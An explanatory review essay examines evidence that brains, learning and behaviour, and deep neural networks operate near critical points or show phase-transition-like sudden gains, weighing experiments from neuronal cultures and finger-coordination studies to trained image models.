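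The experiment is good evidence that the cultures responded to the widest range of shocks at an intermediate level of excitability, but weaker evidence that this level is a critical point. Almost any theory should predict that an intermediate level is best, because tissue with weak excitation misses faint shocks and tissue with weak inhibition already gives its full response to moderate ones. Only κ connects the best level to criticality, and it measures resemblance to one power law in networks of one size. Responses to the same shock also varied most near the critical point, so cultures there covered a wider range of intensities but responded less consistently to each one.

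Some other measures of criticality could not have located the peak. In *Maximum entropy models of neuronal populations at and off criticality*, Simões, Lombardi and colleagues (2025) fitted a probability distribution to each of 15 recordings from cultures treated in the same way. They chose the least-biased distribution that reproduced the recording's firing rates, correlations between pairs of electrodes and degree of synchrony. Such a distribution has the same mathematical form as a physical system at a fixed temperature, and researchers often take a maximum in its specific heat near that temperature as a sign of criticality. This sign was absent in cultures with weakened excitation but just as strong in cultures with weakened inhibition as in undrugged ones.

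### Disturbance and recovery

A brain that regulates its distance from the critical point should restore that distance after a disturbance. Most of Shew and colleagues' cultures returned to their earlier avalanche statistics within about 24 hours after the drug was washed out. This shows that the tissue was undamaged, but it is weak evidence of regulation, because washing removed the disturbance.

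A better test leaves the disturbance in place. In 2019 Zhengyu Ma, Keith Hengen and colleagues recorded individual neurons in the visual cortex of freely behaving animals for long periods, deprived the animals of visual input, and reported that the network returned to the critical regime while the deprivation continued. They relied on the relation between the exponents for avalanche size and duration, which Hengen called "the only true signature of criticality" in a press release from Washington University in St. Louis, *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019). The return suggests that the cortex regulates something. It is evidence that the cortex regulates its distance from a critical point only to the extent that the relation is specific to criticality, which other researchers have since challenged.

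In *Inhibitory Decay and Supercritical Brain Dynamics During Sleep Deprivation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept 26 volunteers awake for 36 hours and scanned them repeatedly with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a proxy for neural activity. The estimated branching parameter rose from 0.98 at the start to 1.08 at the end. The visual and sensorimotor networks shifted most, while the limbic network, which is involved in emotion and memory, stayed close to the critical value of one. In a simulated network, weakening inhibition alone produced a shift in the same direction.

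The starting value of 0.98 is not evidence that rested brains are critical, because Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for counting a signal as an event to bring the first scan as close as possible to a branching parameter of one and a size exponent of 1.5. The rise is more informative, because they kept the threshold fixed afterwards. However, each scan contained only 50 to 80 avalanches, so they pooled the volunteers. They also did no scan after the recovery sleep, so they could not see whether sleep reversed the rise. The shift followed how sleepy people said they felt, but it was largely unrelated to how often they failed to react to a dot on a screen within half a second. If distance from the critical point governed performance in general, it should have predicted those lapses better.

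### The case for a set point

Hengen and Woodrow Shew made the broadest claim for the hypothesis in *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?* (2025). They assume that evolution pressures brains to "optimize computation, broadly defined". Many processes affect how well a brain computes, including development, changes in the strength of connections, and homeostasis (the regulation that keeps a quantity near a target value). Hengen and Shew ask whether these processes all converge on a "universal computational optimum around which the healthy brain tunes itself", and propose that criticality is that optimum.

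Their argument, as summarised in slides published by the National Academies, is that most kinds of brain computation need a wide range of time scales, and a system balanced between stability and instability has them. In a branching process below the critical point, a burst of activity fades to about a third of its size in roughly 1/(1 − s) steps, which is 10 steps at s = 0.9 and 50 at s = 0.98. A network with s close to 1 can therefore hold traces of both recent and older inputs. According to the same slides, many disorders disrupt a long list of functions at once, as one would expect if those functions share a requirement.

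Hengen and Shew go beyond the claim that critical networks have useful properties. In WashU's *A unified theory of the mind*, Hengen calls criticality "the optimal computational state of the brain". The dynamic-range experiments support an optimum for one function in cultured tissue, and the deprivation experiment supports regulation in one area of cortex. Neither shows that memory, attention and movement share the same optimum, as a "unified" set point would require.

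### Slightly below the critical point

Some researchers think that a healthy waking brain runs a little below the critical point. *A scoping review for building a criticality-based conceptual framework of altered states of consciousness* (2023) places both the healthy waking brain and deep (non-REM) sleep below the critical point and epilepsy above it, but describes the evidence as scarce and the methods as inconsistent. Staying below the critical point could protect the brain against runaway activity. According to Quanta Magazine's *Brains May Teeter Near Their Tipping Point* (2018), even some physicists who support the hypothesis now argue that brains stay near the critical point but not exactly at it.

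In Kinouchi and Copelli's model, moving from s = 1 to s = 0.98 reduces the dynamic range by less than 1 dB. For most purposes, then, "slightly subcritical" and "near-critical" describe brains that function in much the same way, and the disagreement matters mainly for the stronger claim that brains regulate themselves toward the critical point itself.

Defenders of criticality reply that a critical network can look subcritical in recordings because experimenters record only a tiny fraction of its neurons, which is known as subsampling. Suppose an avalanche activates 100 neurons at every time step and the electrodes pick up one neuron in 1,000. The chance of detecting any activity in a given step is then about 10%, so one long avalanche appears in the recording as scattered short ones.

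In *The recovery of parabolic avalanches in spatially subsampled neuronal networks at criticality*, Srinivasan, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of subsampling in a simulated network of a million neurons. Subsampling lowered the exponent linking an avalanche's average size to its duration from the critical value of 2 to between 1 and 1.3. Experiments on individual neurons had often reported about 1.3. Srinivasan and colleagues recovered the value of 2 by using wider time bins and counting only moments when enough neurons fired together. This worked even when they sampled 0.1% of the neurons, but failed when they moved the balance of excitation and inhibition more than about 1.4% from its critical value. The same procedure gave an exponent close to 2 in the frontal cortex of awake mice.

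This is a good answer to the claim that single-neuron recordings rule out criticality, but it also creates a problem for other evidence for criticality. Ma and colleagues based their deprivation experiment on the relation between the size and duration exponents, and Srinivasan and colleagues found that this relation becomes unreliable when experimenters record only a fraction of the neurons.

### Similar statistics without criticality

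Alain Destexhe and Jonathan Touboul raise the more basic objection that systems that are not critical can also pass the usual tests. In 2019, a team including Copelli reported that rodents, reptile tissue and cultured slices all satisfied the exponent relation in some range of activity. In *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?* (2021), Destexhe and Touboul noted that the team had not tried its method on any system known not to be critical, and they then tried it on such systems themselves.

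They used two models. One was a standard simulated network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, kept away from any critical point. In the other, artificial neurons fired at random, without cascades, at a rate that drifted up and down over time. They generated 32,000 distributions of avalanche size and duration, and the test favoured a power law over a log-normal distribution for every one. The exponents also satisfied the relation for a broad set of cutoffs.

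Destexhe and Touboul's objection concerns what existing data can distinguish; they do not conclude that the brain is not critical. They say their two models would not satisfy the relation in a very large system if the fit used the largest avalanches instead of the small and medium ones. Recordings contain too few large avalanches for this, so experimenters cut the distribution off, sometimes at durations of only 15 to 25 bins. The objection also applies to Ma and colleagues' experiment, since a disturbance that changed a drifting firing rate might break the relation temporarily.

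Srinivasan and colleagues' procedure may be a stricter test because it fails so close to the critical point. But they saw that failure in their own model after shifting its balance, and a network driven by a drifting rate might behave differently. Running the procedure on Destexhe and Touboul's two models would be an obvious next step.

Data from awake animals also challenge the idea that brains tend to stay near the critical point. Nautilus reports that neurons in awake mice spent most of their time firing out of step, away from the partly synchronised state that Copelli's team had identified as critical in anaesthetised rats. Copelli and a colleague, Pedro Carelli, accepted the challenge to the idea but noted that poor sleep during the experiment could have shifted the mice away from the critical point.

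Cultured neurons alternate between bursts of high activity and quieter periods, and earlier theory had predicted that only the bursts would be critical. Yaghoubi, Orlandi and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and universality in neuronal cultures during "up" and "down" states*, imaged roughly 800 to 1,500 neurons at a time and found scale-free avalanches in both states, after choosing a suitable time scale for each. Their detailed simulations did not reproduce the result for the quiet periods. Either the cultures organise themselves in a way that current models leave out, or these statistics are easier to produce than the theory implies.

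### Several distances in one cortex

Most of these studies assign one distance from the critical point to a whole recording. In *Arousal-informed neuronal avalanches operate near criticality*, Stefens, Rajpal and colleagues (2026) suggest that a single value hides differences between subnetworks. They imaged thousands of individual neurons across the visual cortex of awake mice, using a dye or protein signal that brightens when a neuron fires. They then used an algorithm to separate the activity into patterns that overlap in space and time. The patterns belonged to several subnetworks at different distances from the critical point. Those linked to arousal, or alertness, spread furthest, came closest to the critical point and had the best dynamic range.

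If this holds up, asking whether the cortex is critical or subcritical may be the wrong question, since a single estimate would mix subnetworks that differ. Stefens and colleagues also argue that a narrow field of view misses overlapping avalanches and so makes the cortex look more subcritical than it is. Their result depends on the algorithm separating the patterns correctly. *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems* (Erdi and Ribeiro, 2026) summarises work by Li and colleagues, who analysed a network whose dynamics never changed and found that the width of the time bins and the method of inferring firing from an imaging signal could both strongly distort the exponents. Erdi and Ribeiro list what would count as definitive evidence of criticality among the open questions.

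### A working state, not a new ability

These experiments measured a state that lasts for hours or days, and how well the tissue responds in that state. None of them recorded a brain or a culture acquiring an ability. If Hengen and Shew are right, a healthy brain is near the critical point both before and after it learns a skill, so criticality alone cannot explain why the skill appeared when it did.

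Shew and colleagues note that avalanches first appear in young cortex as its upper layers mature, during the second week in culture. A network that moved to its critical point at that stage would not necessarily gain function abruptly. In Kinouchi and Copelli's model, the dynamic range rises steadily as s approaches one, the critical point, and falls steadily beyond it, with no jump. Distance from the critical point might still affect how readily a network learns, as Chialvo and Bak proposed. To test that, researchers would have to measure the distance before training and see whether it predicts how quickly each animal improves.

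## Are sudden gains in people and animals phase transitions?

The best-controlled example of a transition in human behaviour comes from people wagging their index fingers in time with a metronome. The neuroscientist Scott Kelso reported the experiment in the early 1980s. At low speed, people can easily move their fingers either in-phase, towards and away from each other, or anti-phase, in parallel like windscreen wipers. If someone starts in anti-phase and the metronome speeds up, the fingers switch to in-phase at a critical rate without the person intending it. Slowing down again does not bring back the anti-phase pattern, and people who start in-phase do not switch.

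### The Haken-Kelso-Bunz model

Haken, Kelso and Bunz (1985), in *A theoretical model of phase transitions in human hand movements*, described the switch with a single order parameter, the relative phase φ. This is the gap between the two fingers' positions in their cycles, which is 0° for in-phase movement and 180° for anti-phase. In the model, φ slides downhill on the curve

V(φ) = −a·cos φ − b·cos 2φ

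The first term favours the in-phase pattern and the second favours both patterns equally. The shape of the curve depends only on the ratio k = b/a, which falls as the fingers speed up. With a set to 1, the curvature at 180° is 4k − 1, so the anti-phase pattern sits in a valley when k is above 0.25 and on a hump when k is below 0.25. The barrier between the valleys is (4k − 1)²/(8k) high. It shrinks from 0.25 at k = 0.5 to 0.017 at k = 0.3 and disappears at k = 0.25. The curvature at 0° is 4k + 1, so the in-phase valley remains at every speed, and a person who has switched to the in-phase pattern stays in it when the metronome slows down.

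Haken and colleagues built the model to reproduce the switch and the hysteresis, so reproducing them is only weak evidence for it. Its further predictions are a better test. Near 180°, a small disturbance should die away over a time proportional to 1/(4k − 1), which is five times longer at k = 0.3 than at k = 0.5. If the random noise in the movement stays constant, the spread of φ should more than double as k falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Fuchs and Kelso (2009), in *Movement Coordination*, report that experiments confirmed both predictions. Researchers disturbed the movement at different speeds and found that it took longer to recover as the critical rate approached. The relative phase also fluctuated more before the switch, and some switches came early, as expected if noise can carry the system over a low barrier. Wallenstein, Kelso and Bressler (1995) found a similar rise in fluctuations in electrical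 recordings from the scalp before people switched from moving off the beat to moving on it.

The model also predicts how long a deliberate switch takes. In *Dynamics governs switching among patterns of coordination in biological movement* (Kelso, Scholz and Schoner, 1988), four people changed pattern when they heard a tone. Switching from in-phase to anti-phase took about twice as long as switching back. The model gave average times of 0.85 and 0.41 seconds, close to the measurements, using values of a and b from earlier experiments and one new parameter for the strength of the intention.

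Fuchs and Kelso class the switch as second-order because recovery is slow and fluctuations grow. But the jump in φ from 180° to 0° and the hysteresis point to a first-order transition, and slow recovery can also occur at a first-order transition, as in the first-order example of Landau's function. Strictly speaking, the model demonstrates a bifurcation in one variable, and experimenters can't test whether the switch sharpens with system size because they can't enlarge a pair of hands.

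The switch is a change of pattern rather than a gain in ability, since people can produce both patterns when moving slowly and lose one when moving fast. Zanone and Kelso (1992), in *Evolution of Behavioral Attractors With Learning*, took the same approach to learning, treating it as a change in the layout of the valleys. For most of the gains discussed below, nobody has identified an equivalent of the metronome, a setting that an experimenter can move slowly through the critical value.

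### Learning curves of individual animals

A group average can hide whether a gain was sudden, which a researcher has to know before asking whether it was a phase transition. Suppose 20 rats each go from never responding to a signal to always responding, one at trial 10, the next at trial 20, and so on up to trial 200. The average climbs steadily from 0 to 100%, although no rat improves gradually. *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning curves in neuroscience, traces warnings about this back to the 1930s. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* describes the same problem in experiments where people, monkeys and pigeons learn to sort pictures into categories.

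In 2004 Charles Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam examined individual records from several standard conditioning tasks. Most animals went abruptly from the untrained level of responding to about the level of a well-trained animal, and they did so at widely different times. To measure abruptness, the three fitted each record with a Weibull function,

R(n) = A·[1 − exp(−(n/L)^S)]

where R is the response rate on trial n, A is its final level, L sets when the rise happens, and S sets how steep it is. With S = 1 there is no delay, and the rise from 10% to 90% of the final level stretches over a 22-fold range of trials. With S = 8, the same rise takes place between 0.75L and 1.11L.

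Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, fitted the same function to rats that were learning to approach a food dispenser. Their responses often began late but then increased relatively gradually. A simpler model fitted each rat just as well. In this model, the association strengthens smoothly from the first trial, but the rat responds only once the strength passes a threshold. If each trial closes 2% of the remaining gap to full strength and the threshold is half strength, the rat doesn't respond for the first 34 trials, even though it learns fastest at the start. A long flat stretch in an animal's behaviour is therefore poor evidence that the animal was not learning, and this kind of threshold requires neither a barrier nor competing states.

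### Rule learning in rat prefrontal cortex

Brain recordings can show whether neural activity changes abruptly along with behaviour. In *Abrupt transitions between prefrontal neural ensemble states accompany behavioral transitions*, Durstewitz, Vittoz and colleagues (2010) recorded groups of neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex while rats worked out a new rule. They tracked the neurons' joint activity from trial to trial instead of averaging over many trials. Each rule, familiar and new, had a distinct, lasting activity state. The neurons often switched abruptly from one state to the other around the time the rat's performance shifted.

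This meets one requirement for a transition, since the neural state is an order parameter separate from the score it is meant to explain. Malagon-Vina, Ciocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Fluid network dynamics in the prefrontal cortex during multiple strategy switching*, found a similar pattern in rats that had to change how they navigated. Firing was stable while the rats followed one rule and shifted when they learned another. Maggi, Peyrache and Humphries (2018), in *An ensemble code in medial prefrontal cortex links prior events to outcomes*, found that one pattern of activity recurred after rewarded choices in a maze. It recurred reliably only just before a rat's performance jumped, and it faded soon afterwards. This timing suggests, but does not prove, that the change in the cortex contributes to learning.

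However, prefrontal activity also jumps for many reasons other than learning a rule. *Abrupt changes in the patterns and complexity of anterior cingulate cortex activity* reports a large jump when food appeared in a rat's surroundings. It also describes earlier work in which activity switched within about a second as a rat reached a food cup, and also when a rat entered a different place. If this part of the cortex normally moves between distinct states, a new rule may simply give it one more state to move to. A stronger test would vary how reliably the new rule earns a reward, let each rat settle at each level of reliability, and check whether neural fluctuations peak near the level at which the rat adopts the rule.

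### Before an insight

In *The Self-Organization of Insight*, Stephen and Dixon (2008) proposed that a person who suddenly sees a solution has undergone the kind of reorganisation found in physical systems. Their test case was a puzzle in which people look at a picture of a chain of interlocking gears and predict which way the last one will turn. Most people begin by tracing the motion from gear to gear. Many later discover a shortcut: the last gear turns the same way as the first if the number of gears is odd, and the opposite way if it is even.

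In 2009 Stephen, Dixon and two colleagues gave 32 of these puzzles to 33 undergraduates and recorded their gaze 60 times a second. Twenty-two students found the shortcut, typically around the twentieth puzzle. Before that, they already got 84% of the answers right, and the shortcut multiplied their odds of a correct answer by about five.

The main measure was the entropy of the eye movements. The researchers looked for stretches in which the sequence of gaze directions nearly repeated an earlier stretch, then calculated

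entropy = −Σ p_i · log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of repeats with length i. If all repeats are equally long, the entropy is 0, and if three lengths are equally common, it is 1.58 bits. Over the six puzzles before a discovery, entropy rose and then fell more sharply than it did before other puzzles. The exponent of a power law fitted to the eye movements also helped to predict discovery, while the number and duration of the pauses in a student's gaze did not. In an earlier experiment, hand movements had given similar warning of a simpler discovery, that neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions.

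The entropy result was statistically significant, but not by a wide margin, with a test statistic of 4.99 against a threshold of 3.84. Interpreting it is a bigger problem, because someone who grows dissatisfied with one method and tries others will look around the picture in more varied ways whether or not any barrier is disappearing. Stephen and colleagues took their expected pattern from a three-variable model of heated fluid and deliberately left open whether anything in the puzzle acts as a control parameter. In the finger experiments, by contrast, the model specified in advance how recovery and fluctuations should change with speed.

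Later work studied harder problems. For *Mathematical insights as novel connections* (2022), Tabatabaeian, Deluna and colleagues filmed six doctoral students in mathematics trying to prove conjectures at a blackboard, and noted 24 moments when a student said something like "aha!". They scored each shift of attention between two things on the board by its surprisal, −log₂ of its estimated probability given the earlier shifts. The average was 1.98 bits at ordinary times and 2.14 bits in the minute before an insight, equivalent to probabilities of about 1 in 3.9 and 1 in 4.4. *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians' sudden insights* (2025) confirmed, over 4,653 interactions with the blackboard, that behaviour became increasingly unpredictable before an insight.

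So there seems to be a faint warning sign. Times Higher Education's *Scientists show signs of 'eureka moments' before they happen* links it to research on fragile systems that a small disturbance can tip into a new state. But Scientific American notes that the cause is unclear, because an idea may already have been forming, or the mathematicians may have become frustrated and looked for new connections. In the 2022 data, surprisal was also no lower in the minute after an insight, at 2.19 bits. If the unpredictability came from an old state losing its stability, it should subside once the new state is established, although a minute may be too short to see this. *The temporal dynamics of insight problem solving* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2019) also questions whether the mental restructuring behind an insight is always sudden.

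### Sudden gains in psychotherapy

A sudden gain in psychotherapy is a large improvement in symptoms between one session and the next. About 40% of depressed patients have one, according to *Therapy Processes Associated With Sudden Gains in Cognitive Therapy for Depression*. Patients who have sudden gains also tend to do better in the long run, but some gains are later lost. In *Sudden gains in modular CBT for mental health disorders*, a study of young people with epilepsy, 45% had a sudden gain in progress towards their own goals, and 23% of those later lost it. For disruptive behaviour, 58% of those with a gain lost it.

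*Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology* explains the reasoning behind a transition account. Low mood, poor sleep and trouble concentrating may sustain each other, keeping a person stuck in a stable state. If treatment weakens that state, symptoms should fluctuate more before the person leaves it. There is some evidence for this, as *Sudden gains and early response in routine outpatient psychotherapy* lists high symptom variability among the few known predictors of a sudden gain.

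Chance could produce part of that association. If a patient's weekly score varies randomly around a fixed level with a standard deviation of 3 points, it will drop by 7 points or more between two given sessions about 5% of the time. With a standard deviation of 5 points, that rises to 16%. More variable patients would therefore have more apparent gains even if nobody's condition changed. Requiring the lower scores to persist for several sessions reduces the problem.

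*Characterizing and predicting person-specific, day-to-day, fluctuations in walking behavior* describes a study of people with mood disorders that is less exposed to this objection because it looked for the warning in a different measure. Patients' ratings of the therapy process tended to fluctuate more a few days before a sudden change in symptom severity. This happened before both sudden gains and sudden losses, which fits a state becoming unstable, since instability alone does not determine the direction of the change. A therapist who saw the warning therefore could not tell from it whether the patient was about to improve or get worse.

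Evidence also supports a more ordinary explanation, that patients may simply change their minds about something important and feel better a week later. *Cognitive Processes Associated With Sudden Gains in Cognitive Therapy* compared patients with post-traumatic stress disorder who had sudden gains with similar patients who did not. Negative beliefs about the trauma had already declined in the session before the gain. *A complex systems approach to the study of change in psychotherapy* favours the transition account but says there are too few studies of warning signals for firm conclusions.

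### Unexpected lucidity in severe dementia

Some people with advanced dementia who seem to have lost the ability to converse suddenly speak coherently again. Clinicians call this paradoxical lucidity, or terminal lucidity when it happens shortly before death. In *Is There a Difference Between Terminal Lucidity and Paradoxical Lucidity?*, Peterson, Clapp and colleagues (2022) argue that terminal lucidity is a subtype of paradoxical lucidity. In *Advancing the Science on Unexpected Episodes of Clarity and Lucidity*, Griffin and Eldadah (2021) described the evidence as limited to anecdotes and case studies.

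Surveys suggest that the episodes are not especially rare. Kim, Griffin and colleagues (2021), in *Early Descriptions of Family Caregivers' Experiences With Unexpected Lucidity*, found that more than 60% of family caregivers reported seeing at least one. Most episodes (71%) lasted less than half an hour, and only 10% came in the last week of life. But in older case reports, 41 of 49 cases fell within the last week, according to *Lucidity*, an overview of the subject. Doctors may have been more likely to write up an episode if the patient died soon afterwards.

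In *A Multi-Site Prospective Study of Paradoxical Lucidity in Moderate to Severe Dementia*, Tollock, Leontovich and colleagues (2025) improved on this by asking caregivers to log events as they happened. Caregivers of 93 of the 151 patients recorded a total of 267 lucid episodes. But only about one in nine eligible patients took part, and families who had already seen an episode may have been keener to join. In *Approaches to Investigating Lucidity in ADRD*, Gilmore-Bykovskyi, Griffin and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers do not share a definition of an episode, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

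Tollock and colleagues suggest that a whole network of brain regions may temporarily recover its function. Their figures and those of Kim and colleagues come from caregivers' observations, and neither study measured a transition in the brain. If the reports are accurate, some of the lost capacity had survived in a form the patient could not normally use. A brief shift from one metastable state to another could explain this, but so could a temporary change in alertness, medication or inflammation. Researchers would need brain recordings from before, during and after an episode to distinguish between these explanations. Most episodes also end within half an hour, whereas the other gains discussed here are permanent.

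### Stages in child development

Children's thinking seems to advance in stages. In a well-known test devised by the psychologist Jean Piaget, an adult pours water from a wide glass into a narrow one. Younger children say that there is now more water, and older children say that the amount is the same. In 1992 Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar argued that researchers could check whether such a change is a true discontinuity by using catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how the valleys of a smooth function appear and vanish. They adopted eight signs from the theory, which would look roughly like this in the water test:

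- Sudden jump: a child goes from mostly wrong to mostly right answers between two closely spaced tests.
- Two clusters: most children in a large group score either low or high.
- An empty middle: children do not settle at intermediate scores.
- Hysteresis: as the second glass gets gradually narrower and then wider again, the child changes their answer at different widths in the two directions.
- Divergence: a small difference in some second influence sends two similar children to different levels.
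- Greater variability: a child's answers become less consistent near the change.
- Greater sensitivity: a small hint or distraction has an unusually large effect.
- Slow recovery: after a distraction, the child takes longer to return to their usual answer.

Some of these signs are stronger evidence of a phase transition than others. A test whose questions all depend on one idea will produce jumps and two clusters whenever children grasp the idea at different ages, much as the rats in the averaging example did. Hysteresis and slow recovery are harder to explain without a phase transition, but finding them requires testing the same child repeatedly around the time of the change, and the testing itself may teach the child the answer.

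Fast vocabulary growth can look like a new stage of learning when there is none. According to *Videos and Vocabulary*, children typically go from fewer than 100 words at 18 months to more than 500 at 30 months. Many psychologists took this spurt as evidence that the way children learn words changes during the second year. In 2007 Bob McMurray showed that the spurt can happen without such a change. In his simulations, a child learns many words in parallel, and harder words need more exposure. Vocabulary growth accelerates as long as few words are very easy and many are moderately hard.

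The argument needs only a bell curve. Suppose there are 10,000 words, and the ages at which a child masters them average 48 months with a standard deviation of 12 months. The number of words known at age t is

W(t) = 10,000 · Φ((t − 48)/12)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. This gives about 14 words at 12 months, 62 at 18 months, 228 at 24 months and 668 at 30 months. The child gains nine times as many words in the last six months as in the first six, although the learning process is the same throughout. Adding up many separate achievements has produced a spurt, whereas averaging over many animals concealed one.

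McMurray's result shows that acceleration alone is not evidence of a new stage, but it does not rule one out. *Parental Report via a Mobile App*, the protocol for a study of early language, uses a stricter definition that goes back to Jennifer Ganger and Michael Brent. A child must move from a slow stage to a sustained faster one, and a gradually rising rate does not count. The protocol predicts that only a minority of children will show this. Teaching those children new words of matched difficulty before and after the spurt would test whether the way they learn has changed. If it has, they should need fewer repetitions to learn the later words, while in McMurray's model they would need just as many.

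## Do artificial neural networks operate near a critical point?

Researchers can measure every neuron's activity in an artificial network and set every connection, so they can test ideas about criticality more directly there than in brain tissue. An artificial neuron adds up weighted signals from the previous layer, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the total through an activation function, which typically flattens large values or removes negative ones. A deep network has many layers of these neurons, and a signal has to persist through all of them to affect the output.

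### How a change travels through the layers

Suppose a network's input changes by 0.001 and every layer multiplies the change by the same factor. After 50 layers, a factor of 0.9 reduces the change to about 0.000005, a factor of 1 leaves it at 0.001, and a factor of 1.1 increases it to about 0.12. The Lyapunov exponent is the average natural logarithm of the factor per layer, which is −0.105, 0 and 0.095 in these three cases. In real networks, the factor varies between layers. If four layers multiply a change by 2, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.9, the change becomes 1.35 times as large, and the exponent is ln(1.35)/4, or 0.075. A network with a negative exponent is subcritical, one with a positive exponent is supercritical, and the critical point is at zero.

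A layer can also stretch some changes and shrink others. Researchers therefore often use the largest exponent,

λ = (1/L) · ln Λ

where L is the number of layers and Λ is the greatest factor by which the whole network magnifies any small change to its input. This choice favours positive values. A layer that doubles one component of the signal and halves another has a largest exponent of 0.69, although the two factors cancel.

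### Starting weights at the edge of chaos

Theorists first applied these ideas to untrained networks with random weights. In the ordered phase, two different inputs become more alike at every layer, until the output hardly depends on which one entered. In the chaotic phase, nearly identical inputs grow apart. The boundary between the phases is called the edge of chaos. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) compares it to an absorbing phase transition, in which a system either stays active or enters a state it cannot leave. In a network, the absorbing state is reached when two signals become identical, since no later layer can separate them.

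The boundary matters for training because gradient descent adjusts each early weight according to its effect on the final loss, and that effect passes through the same layers. According to *Deep Learning Theory Review* (2019), gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. Early weights then receive corrections that are either close to zero or far too large.

*Deep Information Propagation* (2016) used this to predict how deep a trainable network can be. The gap between the similarity of two inputs and its final value shrinks as exp(−ℓ/ξ), where ℓ is the layer and ξ is a depth scale. If each layer removes 10% of the remaining gap, ξ is 9.5 layers, and if each removes 1%, ξ is about 100 layers. At the edge of chaos, ξ is infinite. The researchers proposed that a network can learn only if information can pass through it. They tested this by training networks of many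 depths on the image collections MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

The theory assumes infinitely wide layers. In a real layer of N neurons, averages fluctuate by a relative amount of order 1/√N, or about 3% for 1,000 neurons. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) finds that these fluctuations move the edge of chaos to slightly larger weights.

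This work explains why some starting weights make a deep network untrainable. It does not show that a network stays at the edge of chaos while it learns, or that starting there makes the trained network more accurate. Designers can also keep signals stable without starting there, by using normalisation layers, which rescale signals, or skip connections, which carry signals past some of the layers.

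### Avalanches in untrained networks

In *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2026) looked for the avalanche statistics that neuroscientists use as evidence of criticality. They fed random signals into untrained networks 3,000 layers deep. They defined an avalanche as a run of layers over which the signal stayed stronger than at the input. Its duration was the number of layers in the run, and its size was the total excess over those layers.

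Their control parameter was σ², the variance of the weights multiplied by the number of inputs per neuron. The activation function was tanh, an S-shaped curve, and the biases were zero. In an infinitely wide network of this kind, the signal eventually dies out if σ² is 1 or less. Just above 1, its strength settles at approximately

√((σ² − 1)/2)

which is 0.07 at σ² = 1.01 and 0.14 at σ² = 1.04. This is the same square-root growth as in Landau's function, so the network has a true continuous transition in the limit of infinite width.

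In networks 25 to 1,000 neurons wide, avalanche sizes and durations followed power laws. Extrapolated to infinite width, the exponents were 1.34 for size and 1.53 for duration, close to those for Barkhausen noise, the crackle a magnet makes as its regions flip one after another. The exponents also satisfied the relation between size and duration. However, Ghavasieh and colleagues chose σ² at each width by searching for the straightest power laws, so the straightness is not independent evidence of criticality. The difference between the chosen σ² and 1 is more informative. It fell from 0.03 in the narrowest networks to 0.001 in the widest, as it should if the transition lies at σ² = 1.

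In *Tuning Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, Ghavasieh (2025) derived these exponents from the random differences between layers of finite width. In a tanh network, the logarithm of the signal strength takes a small random step at every layer, and at the critical point the steps have no upward or downward trend. An avalanche is then a random walk that leaves its starting level and later returns. The chance that it lasts longer than D layers falls as D^(−1/2), which gives a duration exponent of 3/2. The size of an avalanche that lasts D layers grows as D^(3/2), so the chance that it exceeds size S falls as S^(−1/3), which gives a size exponent of 4/3.

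Other activation functions give exponents of 2 and 3/2, the values for the domino tree at its critical point. The exponents depend on the choice of activation function, so the match with magnets provides little information about how networks learn. Ghavasieh and colleagues also found exponents close to those of the domino tree in ResNets, a family of image networks with skip connections, although the power laws there were less clean.

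Ghavasieh and colleagues also tested which starting weights allow a network to learn. Unless the biases are very small, most points on the edge of chaos are poor starting points. The researchers explain this by comparing biases to a magnetic field, which smooths out a magnet's phase transition and leaves a finite peak in the susceptibility, meaning how strongly the signal responds to a change in σ². In MNIST networks 300 layers deep, training succeeded around this peak and failed along most of the edge of chaos. The position of the peak correlated at 0.98 with the value of σ² at which training began to succeed. This correlation is less impressive than it looks, because both values increase as the biases grow, and quantities that rise together correlate strongly.

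When Ghavasieh and colleagues widened the networks from 200 to 600 neurons, training began to succeed at values of σ² closer to 1, as finite-size scaling predicts. They counted a run as successful only if it reached 97% accuracy on its training examples within 50 passes through them, so the boundary between success and failure is partly due to this rule. The boundary also does not explain why a single network would stall and then suddenly improve. Ghavasieh and colleagues measured avalanches only in untrained networks and do not generally expect a trained network to remain near a critical point, because a task introduces its own scales.

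### Eighty trained image models

In *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, Vock and Meisel (2025) found a link between criticality and performance in trained networks. They analysed 80 publicly available models, developed over about a decade, that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. For each model they calculated the largest Lyapunov exponent and a version of the branching parameter, which is the average activity of the output layer divided by that of the input layer. All 80 models were supercritical, and the more accurate ones tended to be closer to the critical point.

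Newer networks were both more accurate and closer to criticality. Release year had a rank correlation of 0.72 with accuracy and −0.46 with the Lyapunov exponent. Anything else that changed steadily over the decade, such as training methods, could therefore produce a correlation between accuracy and closeness to criticality. Vock and Meisel fitted 15 statistical models that allowed for differences between types of architecture, using various combinations of size and distance from criticality. Measures of size alone explained 7% to 20% of the variation in accuracy, measures of criticality alone explained 32% to 50%, and all of them together explained more than 60%. Size is therefore unlikely to account for the whole link between criticality and accuracy. None of the 15 models included release year, so it could still account for the link. Comparing networks released in the same year would be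 a simple check.

Size also affects the exponent because the formula divides by L, the number of layers. A network that magnifies a change 100 times has an exponent of 0.46 if it has 10 layers and 0.046 if it has 100. Deeper models will therefore look closer to critical even if their overall sensitivity is the same. Vock and Meisel anticipated this and found that Λ, which is not divided by L, also predicted accuracy.

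A further comparison used pairs of models with the same architecture but different training recipes. The newer recipe raised accuracy by a median of 2.81% and moved most models closer to the critical point. Architecture can't explain these differences, since it was the same within each pair, but the recipe may have caused both changes separately. For example, many modern recipes discourage overconfident answers, which keeps the numbers in the output layer small. That would lower the branching parameter even if the signal travelled no better through the layers.

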